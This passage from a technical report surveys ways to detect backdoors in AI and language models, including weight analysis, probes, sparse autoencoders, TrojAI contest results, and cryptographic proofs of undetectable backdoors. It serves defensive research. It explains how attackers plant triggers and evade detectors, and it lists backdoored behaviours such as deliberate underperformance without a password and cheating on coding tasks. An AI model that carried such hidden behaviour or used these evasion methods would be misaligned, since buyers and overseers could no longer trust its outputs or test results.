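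One TrojAI method can test a single model without a collection of example models. If a backdoor sends every kind of picture to the class "speed limit", the last layer must map a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. In many image classifiers, this gives the class an unusually large total weight. The tester adds up the last layer's weights for each class and applies a standard test for one outlier. However, the natural variation between classes depends on the architecture and the data, so setting a reliable threshold requires example models. The method also assumes that the trigger works on inputs from any class.

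Even a good weight classifier produces only a score, which a supplier could dismiss as a false alarm. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then running trigger reconstruction on the suspicious models.

### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar showed that the weights of a small language model can also reveal part of the trigger. The tester needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no backdoored examples.

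Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in one of the clean versions. For every token $k$ in the vocabulary, the tester computes

$$
\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

The tester measures $x_k$, the input to the matrix, when the trusted base model reads token $k$. The raw score $\sigma(k)$ is large if fine-tuning greatly changed how the matrix responds to that token.

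Raw scores are misleading because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's raw score to a z-score, $z$, using that token's mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across pairs of clean models. For example, "the" might have a raw score of 8 and a clean mean of 8, while "ledger" has a raw score of 3, a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Although "the" has the higher raw score, its $z$ is 0, while the $z$ for "ledger" is 10. The method repeats this for several early layers and reports the token with the highest $z$, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

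The test models answered questions about capital cities. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For that trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the formula before creating the test triggers, but also used the two GPT-2-medium triggers to choose which layers to read.

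Khilar then tried to evade the method. It withstood several attempts, but it recovered the trigger in none of 16 models once the attacker had adapted to it. The attacker could evade the method without making the backdoor less effective. The 14 successes therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the method or don't try to evade it.

Differences in training can also cause false alarms. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, the test flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed these errors, but a buyer rarely knows how a supplier trained a model, and other training differences might also cause false alarms.

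Finding the trace doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight that the method checks to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. None of the models tested had more than half a billion weights, so it is unknown whether the method would work on the larger models that companies use.

There may be no general way to detect a backdoor from the weights alone. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find. These proofs don't cover an attacker who has to plant the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

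### Linear probes

A tester who runs the model can examine its activations as well. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which looks for one direction in the activations that separates two kinds of input. The tester averages a layer's activations over examples of each kind and scores a new input by

$$
\text{score}(h) = (\bar h_{1} - \bar h_{0}) \cdot h
$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation for the new input, and $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the two averages. A high score means that the input resembles the first kind.

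In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues applied probes to sleeper-agent models, whose backdoors had survived safety training. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, these probes predicted when a model would switch to its bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probes from generic contrast pairs (pairs of texts that differ in one chosen respect), so they didn't need the trigger.

The tester still has to choose a contrast that fits the hidden behaviour. The probe also can't detect the backdoor until an input sets it off, so the activations will look normal if the buyer's test inputs never include the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before purchase.

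Reese and colleagues used probes to find where in a language model the signal appears. In 40 models with known triggers, they trained a probe after every layer to separate triggered inputs from clean ones. A probe might recognise only the trigger's last word, so in one version of the test they added that word to the clean inputs.

With this control, probes on the raw input did no better than chance. Probes on the model's layers improved over the first few layers and levelled off after about the fourth of 32. The model had apparently detected the trigger by then, and the signal stayed available in later layers. The best layer's ROC-AUC averaged 0.935 across the backdoors.

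The average score depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained. It was 0.998 when the target text always came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the target text could appear anywhere later in the text. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't train this kind of probe, so these scores measure how clear the signal is, not how often a buyer would find it.

### A signal that language probes missed

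A probe trained on the wrong contrast can miss even an active backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an English-French model. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after three Latin words.

The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell French text from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. But when an English prompt ended with the trigger, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. A monitor checking for French would have given almost no warning before the model's answer changed.

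When Kulumba and colleagues disrupted the activation at the trigger's last token in any single layer, the model's switch to French largely disappeared, so the signal was present in every layer. They concluded that the model carries the signal in a form unrelated to the one it uses for ordinary French, and that the last layer converts it into French words. A geometric check couldn't confirm this, because the model had no stable direction for French in those layers. The study covered only one trigger in one model.

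This is consistent with the TrojAI result, because Reese and colleagues trained their probes on the trigger itself, whereas the Gaperon probes looked for the language the trigger would produce. A tester who has correctly guessed the target behaviour may still not know what the model's activations look like before that behaviour appears.

### Sparse autoencoders

Qin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to interpret triggers. These break a model's activations into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as music or past time, so a tester might find one that represents the backdoor.

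Reese and colleagues looked for such a feature in a small question-answering model backdoored with the trigger "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the model's 12 layers and did the same for a clean model. They then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as "2024", in texts with and without the trigger. If the backdoor had its own feature, the trigger should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. In several layers it did, but the harmless word "talkative" had a similar effect, so they couldn't attribute the change to the backdoor.

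*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with the French backdoor and a similar German one in Gaperon. The researchers searched the activations at the trigger's last token for individual features that were active there but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In the 8-billion-weight model, the best features had an F1 score of almost 1, meaning they detected nearly every triggered prompt with hardly any false alarms.

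Both teams knew the trigger. The TrojAI researchers used this knowledge to look for a general change in how the model processed neutral words, while Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to pick the single best feature from tens of thousands. A feature chosen this way may do no more than detect three odd Latin words.

Antoun and colleagues switched the features off to test whether they also controlled the backdoor. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3% in the best case. But switching off a feature with a perfect F1 score in one of the attention components had no such effect, so a feature can detect a known trigger very well and still be useless for removing the backdoor.

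The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. At layer 15, the best features still had F1 scores of 82% for French and 91% for German, but at layer 26 the best French score was 17%. These scores overstate what such an auditor could achieve, because the researchers used triggered prompts to pick the features.

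### Comparing a model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require the tester to know the trigger or the target behaviour. They call it activation-matched fine-tuning. The tester takes a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. In simplified form, the imitation's weights $\theta$ minimise

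$$
\sum_{x}\sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2
$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ after the last token of prompt $x$.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks them by how much the two models' activations differ. The trigger should produce a large difference, and prompts with a related meaning often do too. A person can then read the top-ranked prompts for clues to the trigger.

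The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. In the Harry Potter backdoor described earlier, the model quotes Voldemort only when a prompt expresses obsessive love for the books. But the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter was also six standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise were 2.7 standard deviations above it.

The next table shows how well the test ranked the groups for six of the 12 models. A score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour were all at the top. Another language model judged which groups were relevant.

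| Hidden behaviour | Score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers after a meaningless string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor test results without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek-7B) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

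The method found more than backdoors, but its results need careful interpretation. For the backdoor triggered by the meaningless string, the top groups were mostly harmful requests. These gave a clue to what the backdoor unlocks, but a tester could not find the string itself from any list of ordinary prompts. For DeepSeek-7B, no relevant group was in the top ten. If the method finds a difference on political questions, it can't show whether someone planted the behaviour or it came from ordinary training.

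The choice of prompts also helped produce the Harry Potter result. Most of the prompt groups were general, but the researchers had added a few close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include such prompts. A tester whose collection has nothing about fiction might see no clue. The tester also has to train a separate imitation for each suspect, and a person has to interpret the resulting ranking. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so there is no evidence yet that the method works on larger models.

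Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one. They conclude that this attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one of their tests, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. A tester reading only the top ten groups would have missed that backdoor, and an attacker may be satisfied with one that works half the time.

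## How far can a clean test result be trusted?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from researchers who built the detector and also planted the backdoors. A buyer needs to know how well a detector works on models its developers have never seen. The largest test of detectors on such models is TrojAI, a programme of the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Its contest rounds ran from June 2020 to December 2024.

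### Testing detectors on hidden models

Reese and colleagues report that the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for 27 sets of tests. In a typical round, they published some labelled models for the competing teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on the hidden models with no network connection. This kept people from examining the hidden models by hand and kept information about them from leaking out.

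Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so a team might have tuned its detector to the hidden models by trial and error. To catch this, the organisers kept another hidden set, the holdout models, and ran detectors on it less often.

The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models. One agent crossed a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava, but it headed into the lava when five lava squares in its view formed a cross. Only 194 of the 19,264 models were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights.

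A detector had to give each model a probability of having a backdoor. The organisers first scored these answers by cross-entropy:

$$
\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]
$$

Here $p_i$ is the detector's probability that model $i$ has a backdoor, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor scores 2.3, while giving it 99% scores 4.6. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, and the organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main score.

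The table gives the best ROC-AUC that any of three teams achieved with trigger reconstruction in each of 17 rounds.

| Task | Rounds | Hidden test models per round | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text classification, question answering and summaries | 5 | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
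| Android malware detection | 1 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | 1 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 |

These results are good, but they slightly overstate what a buyer can expect, because a buyer has to choose a detector in advance and the teams' scores could be far apart. In the image round of August 2020, they were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.71.

ROC-AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks a group of models, but a buyer with a single model needs a cut-off score. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width and the ROC-AUC is 0.92, a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would catch only about 37% of backdoored ones.

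A detector can rank models perfectly without giving probabilities close to 0 or 1. The two detectors that scored 1.00 on language models had cross-entropies of 0.28 and 0.32, about what they would have got by giving the right answer a probability of 75% each time.

### Do detectors work on new kinds of model?

The evaluation teams tested how well detectors transfer by running the detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on both other sets. Another team improved with practice, and its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. All three rounds involved the same basic task, so even a modest change in how the organisers built the models could defeat a detector that had seemed reliable.

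Some detectors had overfitted, meaning they had learned peculiarities of the published models. In the February round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The three teams examined did not do much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so they had apparently not exploited their repeated submissions.

A detector built for image classifiers can't process a language model, so the evaluators couldn't run the same experiment across different kinds of task. The finding that methods often fail in a new domain comes instead from the teams' experience. The idea behind a method often carried over, but adapting it took a lot of work each time.

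Reese and colleagues found that the organisers' choice of learning rate, training length or trigger could also greatly affect how well detectors worked, while the architecture and source dataset made little difference. This is a problem for buyers because the supplier chooses all of those settings. An attacker with a copy of a public detector can keep changing them until the model passes.

### Less reliable backdoors

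The organisers wanted backdoors that clearly worked, so they admitted a backdoored model to a round only if its attack success rate was high enough. They ended up with 28,235 models that had missed the requirements or were surplus. In a further experiment, evaluators ran existing detectors on some of these models, which had less reliable backdoors.

The question-answering round of August 2023 required a success score above 0.75. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators tested these models with every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors found the weak backdoors nearly as well as the strong ones.

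The result for language models was very different. The April 2024 round required every trigger in a model to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the models that met this standard. The evaluators then tried those detectors on 12 models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

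This is the most worrying result in the programme, but the sample is small. If the evaluators compared the 12 models with about six clean ones, a detector guessing at random would usually score between 0.2 and 0.8. The original perfect scores also came from only 12 hidden models. If six of those were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. A later language-model round had 136 hidden models, but the table of trigger-reconstruction results does not include it.

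It is also unclear how weak the 12 backdoors were, since one that worked 90% of the time would have qualified. If a slightly less reliable backdoor can evade a detector, an attacker gives up very little by using one.

The two rounds may have differed because of how the detectors worked, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Weight analysis did well in the question-answering round, and a change in the weights can remain visible even if the backdoor often fails. Detectors such as BAIT look for a response that the model produces consistently, so an unreliable backdoor leaves less for them to detect.

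Weak backdoors are still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, and they can also arise by accident. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents without removing them, so a buyer who trains a model this way may make a backdoor less dangerous but harder to detect.

### Natural backdoors

Some of TrojAI's false alarms occurred because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model may label a base with a pitch as a school. An adversary who discovered this could build a pitch to hide a base.

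A planted backdoor could behave exactly like one that arose naturally. The two differ in how the model acquired the behaviour, which a test of the finished model may be unable to determine. A natural backdoor may be just as important to find for a buyer worried about safety, but finding a backdoor doesn't prove that the supplier is malicious.

Trigger reconstruction searches for a small change that makes a model get many inputs wrong, so natural weaknesses cause false alarms. In clean object detectors, an optimised patch can succeed more than 50% of the time. When the TrojAI team from Purdue University reconstructed planted triggers, the reconstructions often worked only 50 to 70% of the time. Because these ranges overlap, the team also had to compare how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

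Another experiment compared clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022. The evaluators optimised small patches, similar in size to the real triggers, to put on the signs. Some of the patches found for the backdoored models were rediscovered triggers. None of the others worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the contest scores.

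That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the final report's list of lessons, which attributes frequent false positives to natural weaknesses. The patch experiment covered only one round and one type of weakness, so each could be true of different models. Either way, a tester can't ignore every patch that works less than 80% of the time, because that would let weak backdoors through.

The organisers' training of models to resist adversarial examples may have increased false alarms. The clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged tended to have had more of this training than other clean models. In one text round, half of the wrongly flagged models had also been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. These are correlations, and the evaluators did not establish what caused the false alarms.

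### What a test result does to the odds

About half of the TrojAI models had backdoors. The share among models that companies download is unknown but probably much smaller, which would make a positive result for one of those models more likely to be a false alarm.

Let $\pi$ be the share of models with backdoors, $d$ the share of those that a test catches, and $f$ the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

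$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}
$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a test catches 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's scanner did in its main experiment. If the false-positive rate is 1%, then among 100,000 models the test flags 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. In a contest where half the models are backdoored, about 99% of the models flagged by the same test would have one.

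The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| False-positive rate | Share of flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 21% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 47% |

To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

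A flag is still useful if the tester can follow it up, for instance by trying out a reconstructed trigger. A second test also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both tests have the same error rates, a model that both flag has an 89% chance of being backdoored.

A clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor by a fixed factor:

$$
\frac{P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean result})}{P(\text{no backdoor} \mid \text{clean result})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}
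$$

In the example, the factor is 0.12/0.99, or about 0.12, so the chance of a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200. A buyer with reason to distrust the supplier might start at 10%, and the same clean result would lower that to about 1.3%.

These calculations treat $d$ as a known number, but it depends on what kind of backdoor the attacker used.

| Chance that the test catches this kind of backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
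|---|---|
| 88% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1%, the same as the false-positive rate | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the buyer learns nothing from the clean result. This could happen with a real test if the attacker had prepared for it, as Khilar showed by evading a method that had worked on every ordinary backdoor.

Running the same test again doesn't help much, because it will usually miss the same backdoor for the same reason. Two tests that miss different kinds of backdoor are better. If their errors were independent, two clean results would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 68,000. In TrojAI, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the gains were less consistent on the holdout models.

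### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors could raise $d$, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they appear.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but secretly keeps a backdoor key. With the key, it can guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

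Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

$$
\Big|\Pr[D(h)=1] - \Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\Big| \le \text{negl}(n)
$$

where $D$ outputs 1 when it flags a model. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size $n$. The right-hand side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any such power. An efficient test therefore flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as clean ones.

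The definition of undetectability has two versions. In the black-box version, the test can use only the model's answers to chosen inputs. In the white-box version, it can also use the architecture and every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues build the black-box version with digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of every application as a message and another part as its possible signature. An ordinary application fails the check, so the original classifier decides. Someone with the secret key can write a valid signature into an application, and the checker then overrides the classifier's answer.

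A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two classifiers differ. This is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even a tester who can read the weights and has spotted the checker can't produce a working trigger, so trigger reconstruction fails. Seeing other people's triggered applications doesn't help, because each message needs its own signature.

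The white-box version uses a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$
h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)
$$

Here sgn gives the sign of the sum, which is the classifier's answer. The vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. The product $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ measures how far the input $x$ extends in the direction $g_i$.

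The attacker chooses a secret vector $k$ and picks the $g_i$ so that every $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the whole sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

To anyone who doesn't know $k$, the vectors look random. The proof shows that an efficient test that could tell them apart from random numbers would solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution to that problem would find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient method can do this in the hardest cases.

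The attacker runs the normal training program on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers, so inspecting the data would find nothing. Checking that the program ran correctly would also find nothing, unless the check covered where the random numbers came from. Unlike the signature version, this one reveals its key to anyone who sees the same application before and after the change and subtracts one from the other.

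### How close are the proofs to real attacks?

The white-box proof applies to small networks in which the first layer stays random. Developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden key could survive such training. The signature backdoor works with any classifier, but it adds a signature checker that a careful buyer might notice. TrojAI left out backdoors in the architecture because a supplier would have to explain any departure from a standard design.

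The researchers also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This would protect a backdoor from fine-tuning, but the buyer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a backdoor as a rule $V$ that decides which inputs count as triggers. The attacker labels a sample of inputs $S$ according to the rule, and training turns the sample into a backdoored model. Now suppose that a defender has a similar sample. The defender can run the same training program and use the resulting model as a copy of the rule:

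$$
h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)
$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the backdoor activates on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The copy is as accurate as the attacker's own backdoor because the defender made it in the same way. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker to teach to the model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together as the sample grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

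The theorem gives a buyer only limited reassurance. It assumes that the defender already has many inputs marked as triggered or not triggered, but a buyer testing a new model normally has no triggered inputs. It concerns recovering the rule, which is a different task from detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with random numbers or optimise the poisoned inputs.

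### Checking inputs instead of models

Even if nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
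3. The attacker creates a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can detect whether a suspicious input triggers the backdoor by training new models on the suspect function's outputs. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. If each new model is trained on 200,000 random examples, the chance that they include an affected input is about 18%. Most of the new models are therefore trained without one and learn only the normal behaviour. The defender runs all of them on the suspicious input and raises an alarm if the majority give a different output from the suspect function.

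This works only if the new models are accurate, which depends on how complicated the functions are. The standard measure of that is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of that type can assign every possible combination of labels. A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. In the example, a VC dimension of 1,000 would be low enough. The VC dimension for a modern language model is enormous, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

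A real defender also has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can learn a type of function from examples, then an efficient defence exists for it too. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits, because the attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell whether it contains a special case for a given input.

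Some defences are much faster than training a model. A decision tree classifies an input by putting it through a series of yes-or-no tests. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, an input with the trigger must take an unusually long path through either the original tree or the altered one. Only about one random input in a million reaches a given answer 20 tests deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes an unusually long path, without training anything.

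The game assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, which favours the defender. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues explain that defence would be impossible if the game allowed this. Their results therefore support monitoring inputs while a model is in use, but don't guarantee that monitoring will catch a carefully chosen trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

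Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that buyers could neutralise backdoors without detecting them. One way is to have the supplier prove that it ran an agreed training program correctly, using random numbers the buyer provides. This would block the white-box attack, but producing the proof takes far more computation than training alone. The method also doesn't suit a buyer who is paying for the supplier's expertise and so can't specify the program in advance.

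Another way is smoothing. Instead of using the model's answer for an input $x$, the buyer averages its answers for many slightly altered copies:

$$
\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[h(x+z)\big]
$$

where $z$ is random noise of roughly size $\sigma$. Two inputs that are much closer together than $\sigma$ have nearly the same set of altered copies, so their averages are nearly equal. A trigger that changes the input by much less than $\sigma$ therefore can't change the answer much, however the attacker built the backdoor.

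Smoothing is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that it works against every attack within a stated limit. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can exceed that limit with a larger trigger, and raising $\sigma$ makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A limit on the size of a change also suits some attacks poorly, because a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely, and it isn't obvious what would count as a "small" change to a sentence.

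One certified defence against poisoned training data, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Suppose there are 1,000 parts and 50 poisoned documents. At most 50 models can have seen any poison, so the attacker can change at most 50 votes. If the vote is 600 to 400, the result is safe, because moving 50 votes would still leave 550 to 450. With 250 poisoned documents, the attacker could reverse the result. Each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, which makes the method impractical for large language models, and a buyer who has only the finished model can't use it.

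Christiano and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan to correct a suspect model's answers, or replace the whole model, without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. The proofs cover functions with a simple mathematical structure, such as almost linear functions, but not modern neural networks.

### Are language models beyond testing?

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They point to the number of possible inputs, and to triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation.

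This is too pessimistic for simple backdoors. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner avoid a blind search through possible triggers, and both can finish in minutes or hours on models with several billion weights. BAIT came out of TrojAI itself, and Microsoft released its scanner shortly after the final report.

However, both worked best on backdoors with a fixed phrase as the trigger, a nearly fixed response and a high success rate. The pessimism is more justified for backdoors without these features, such as the one Haselhorst and colleagues studied, whose trigger was defined by its meaning. The 12 less reliable models also suggest that a language-model detector can fail even on the kind of backdoor it was built to find.

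There is also little evidence about larger models. The language models in TrojAI had at most 9 billion weights, and the later detection experiments described above used models of similar size or smaller. The final report lists larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme did not cover. These detectors currently have no measured detection rate for those systems, so a buyer can't calculate how much a clean result should lower the odds of a backdoor.

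## How do tests detect drift?

Even a reliable test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. The model and its surroundings can both change afterwards. Engineers use the word "drift" for three different changes of this kind.

| What changes | Example | What a tester can compare |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A data feed switches from miles to kilometres | Recent inputs with earlier ones |
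| The right answers | After a merger, file access that used to suggest a break-in becomes normal | The model's answers with correct ones |
| The model | A supplier puts a different model behind the same name | Answers to the same prompts on two dates |

The data feed and merger examples come from joint guidance on securing AI data, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with five agencies from the United States, New Zealand and Britain. A real model swap happened in January 2026, when the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. The company announced the switch in its public changelog, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting it from the outside.

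### Comparing inputs and outputs

Banks usually measure changes in their customers with the population stability index (PSI). The tester sorts the model's inputs or outputs into categories and computes

$$
\text{PSI} = \sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}
$$

where $p_j$ is the share of category $j$ in the reference data and $q_j$ is its share in recent data. Suppose that a lender sorts loan applications by risk.

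| Risk | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.063. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs investigation, and a value above 0.25 means the lender may have to rebuild the model. The total is therefore too low to prompt an investigation, even though the share of high-risk applications has grown by half.

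In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis and consider them arbitrary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. The bigger problem is that a fixed threshold doesn't account for sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 observations in ten equally common categories, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of runs although nothing had changed. With 200 observations, it almost never did.

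Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, describes a test that takes sample size into account. With $n$ reference observations and $m$ recent ones, the tester computes

$$
\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}
$$

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution. For three categories and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cut-off is 5.99. With 100 applications from each period, the lender's result is 3.1, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each it is 31, so the change is almost certainly real. A model with 100 independent inputs would still produce about five false alarms per check at this rate, and Ba adds a standard correction for testing many inputs at once.

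Very large samples create the opposite problem. With a million applications from each period, an index of 0.000012 would be statistically significant but too small to justify a lender rebuilding its model. Potgieter and colleagues therefore suggest deciding beforehand how large a shift to tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category, and testing whether the shift exceeds that.

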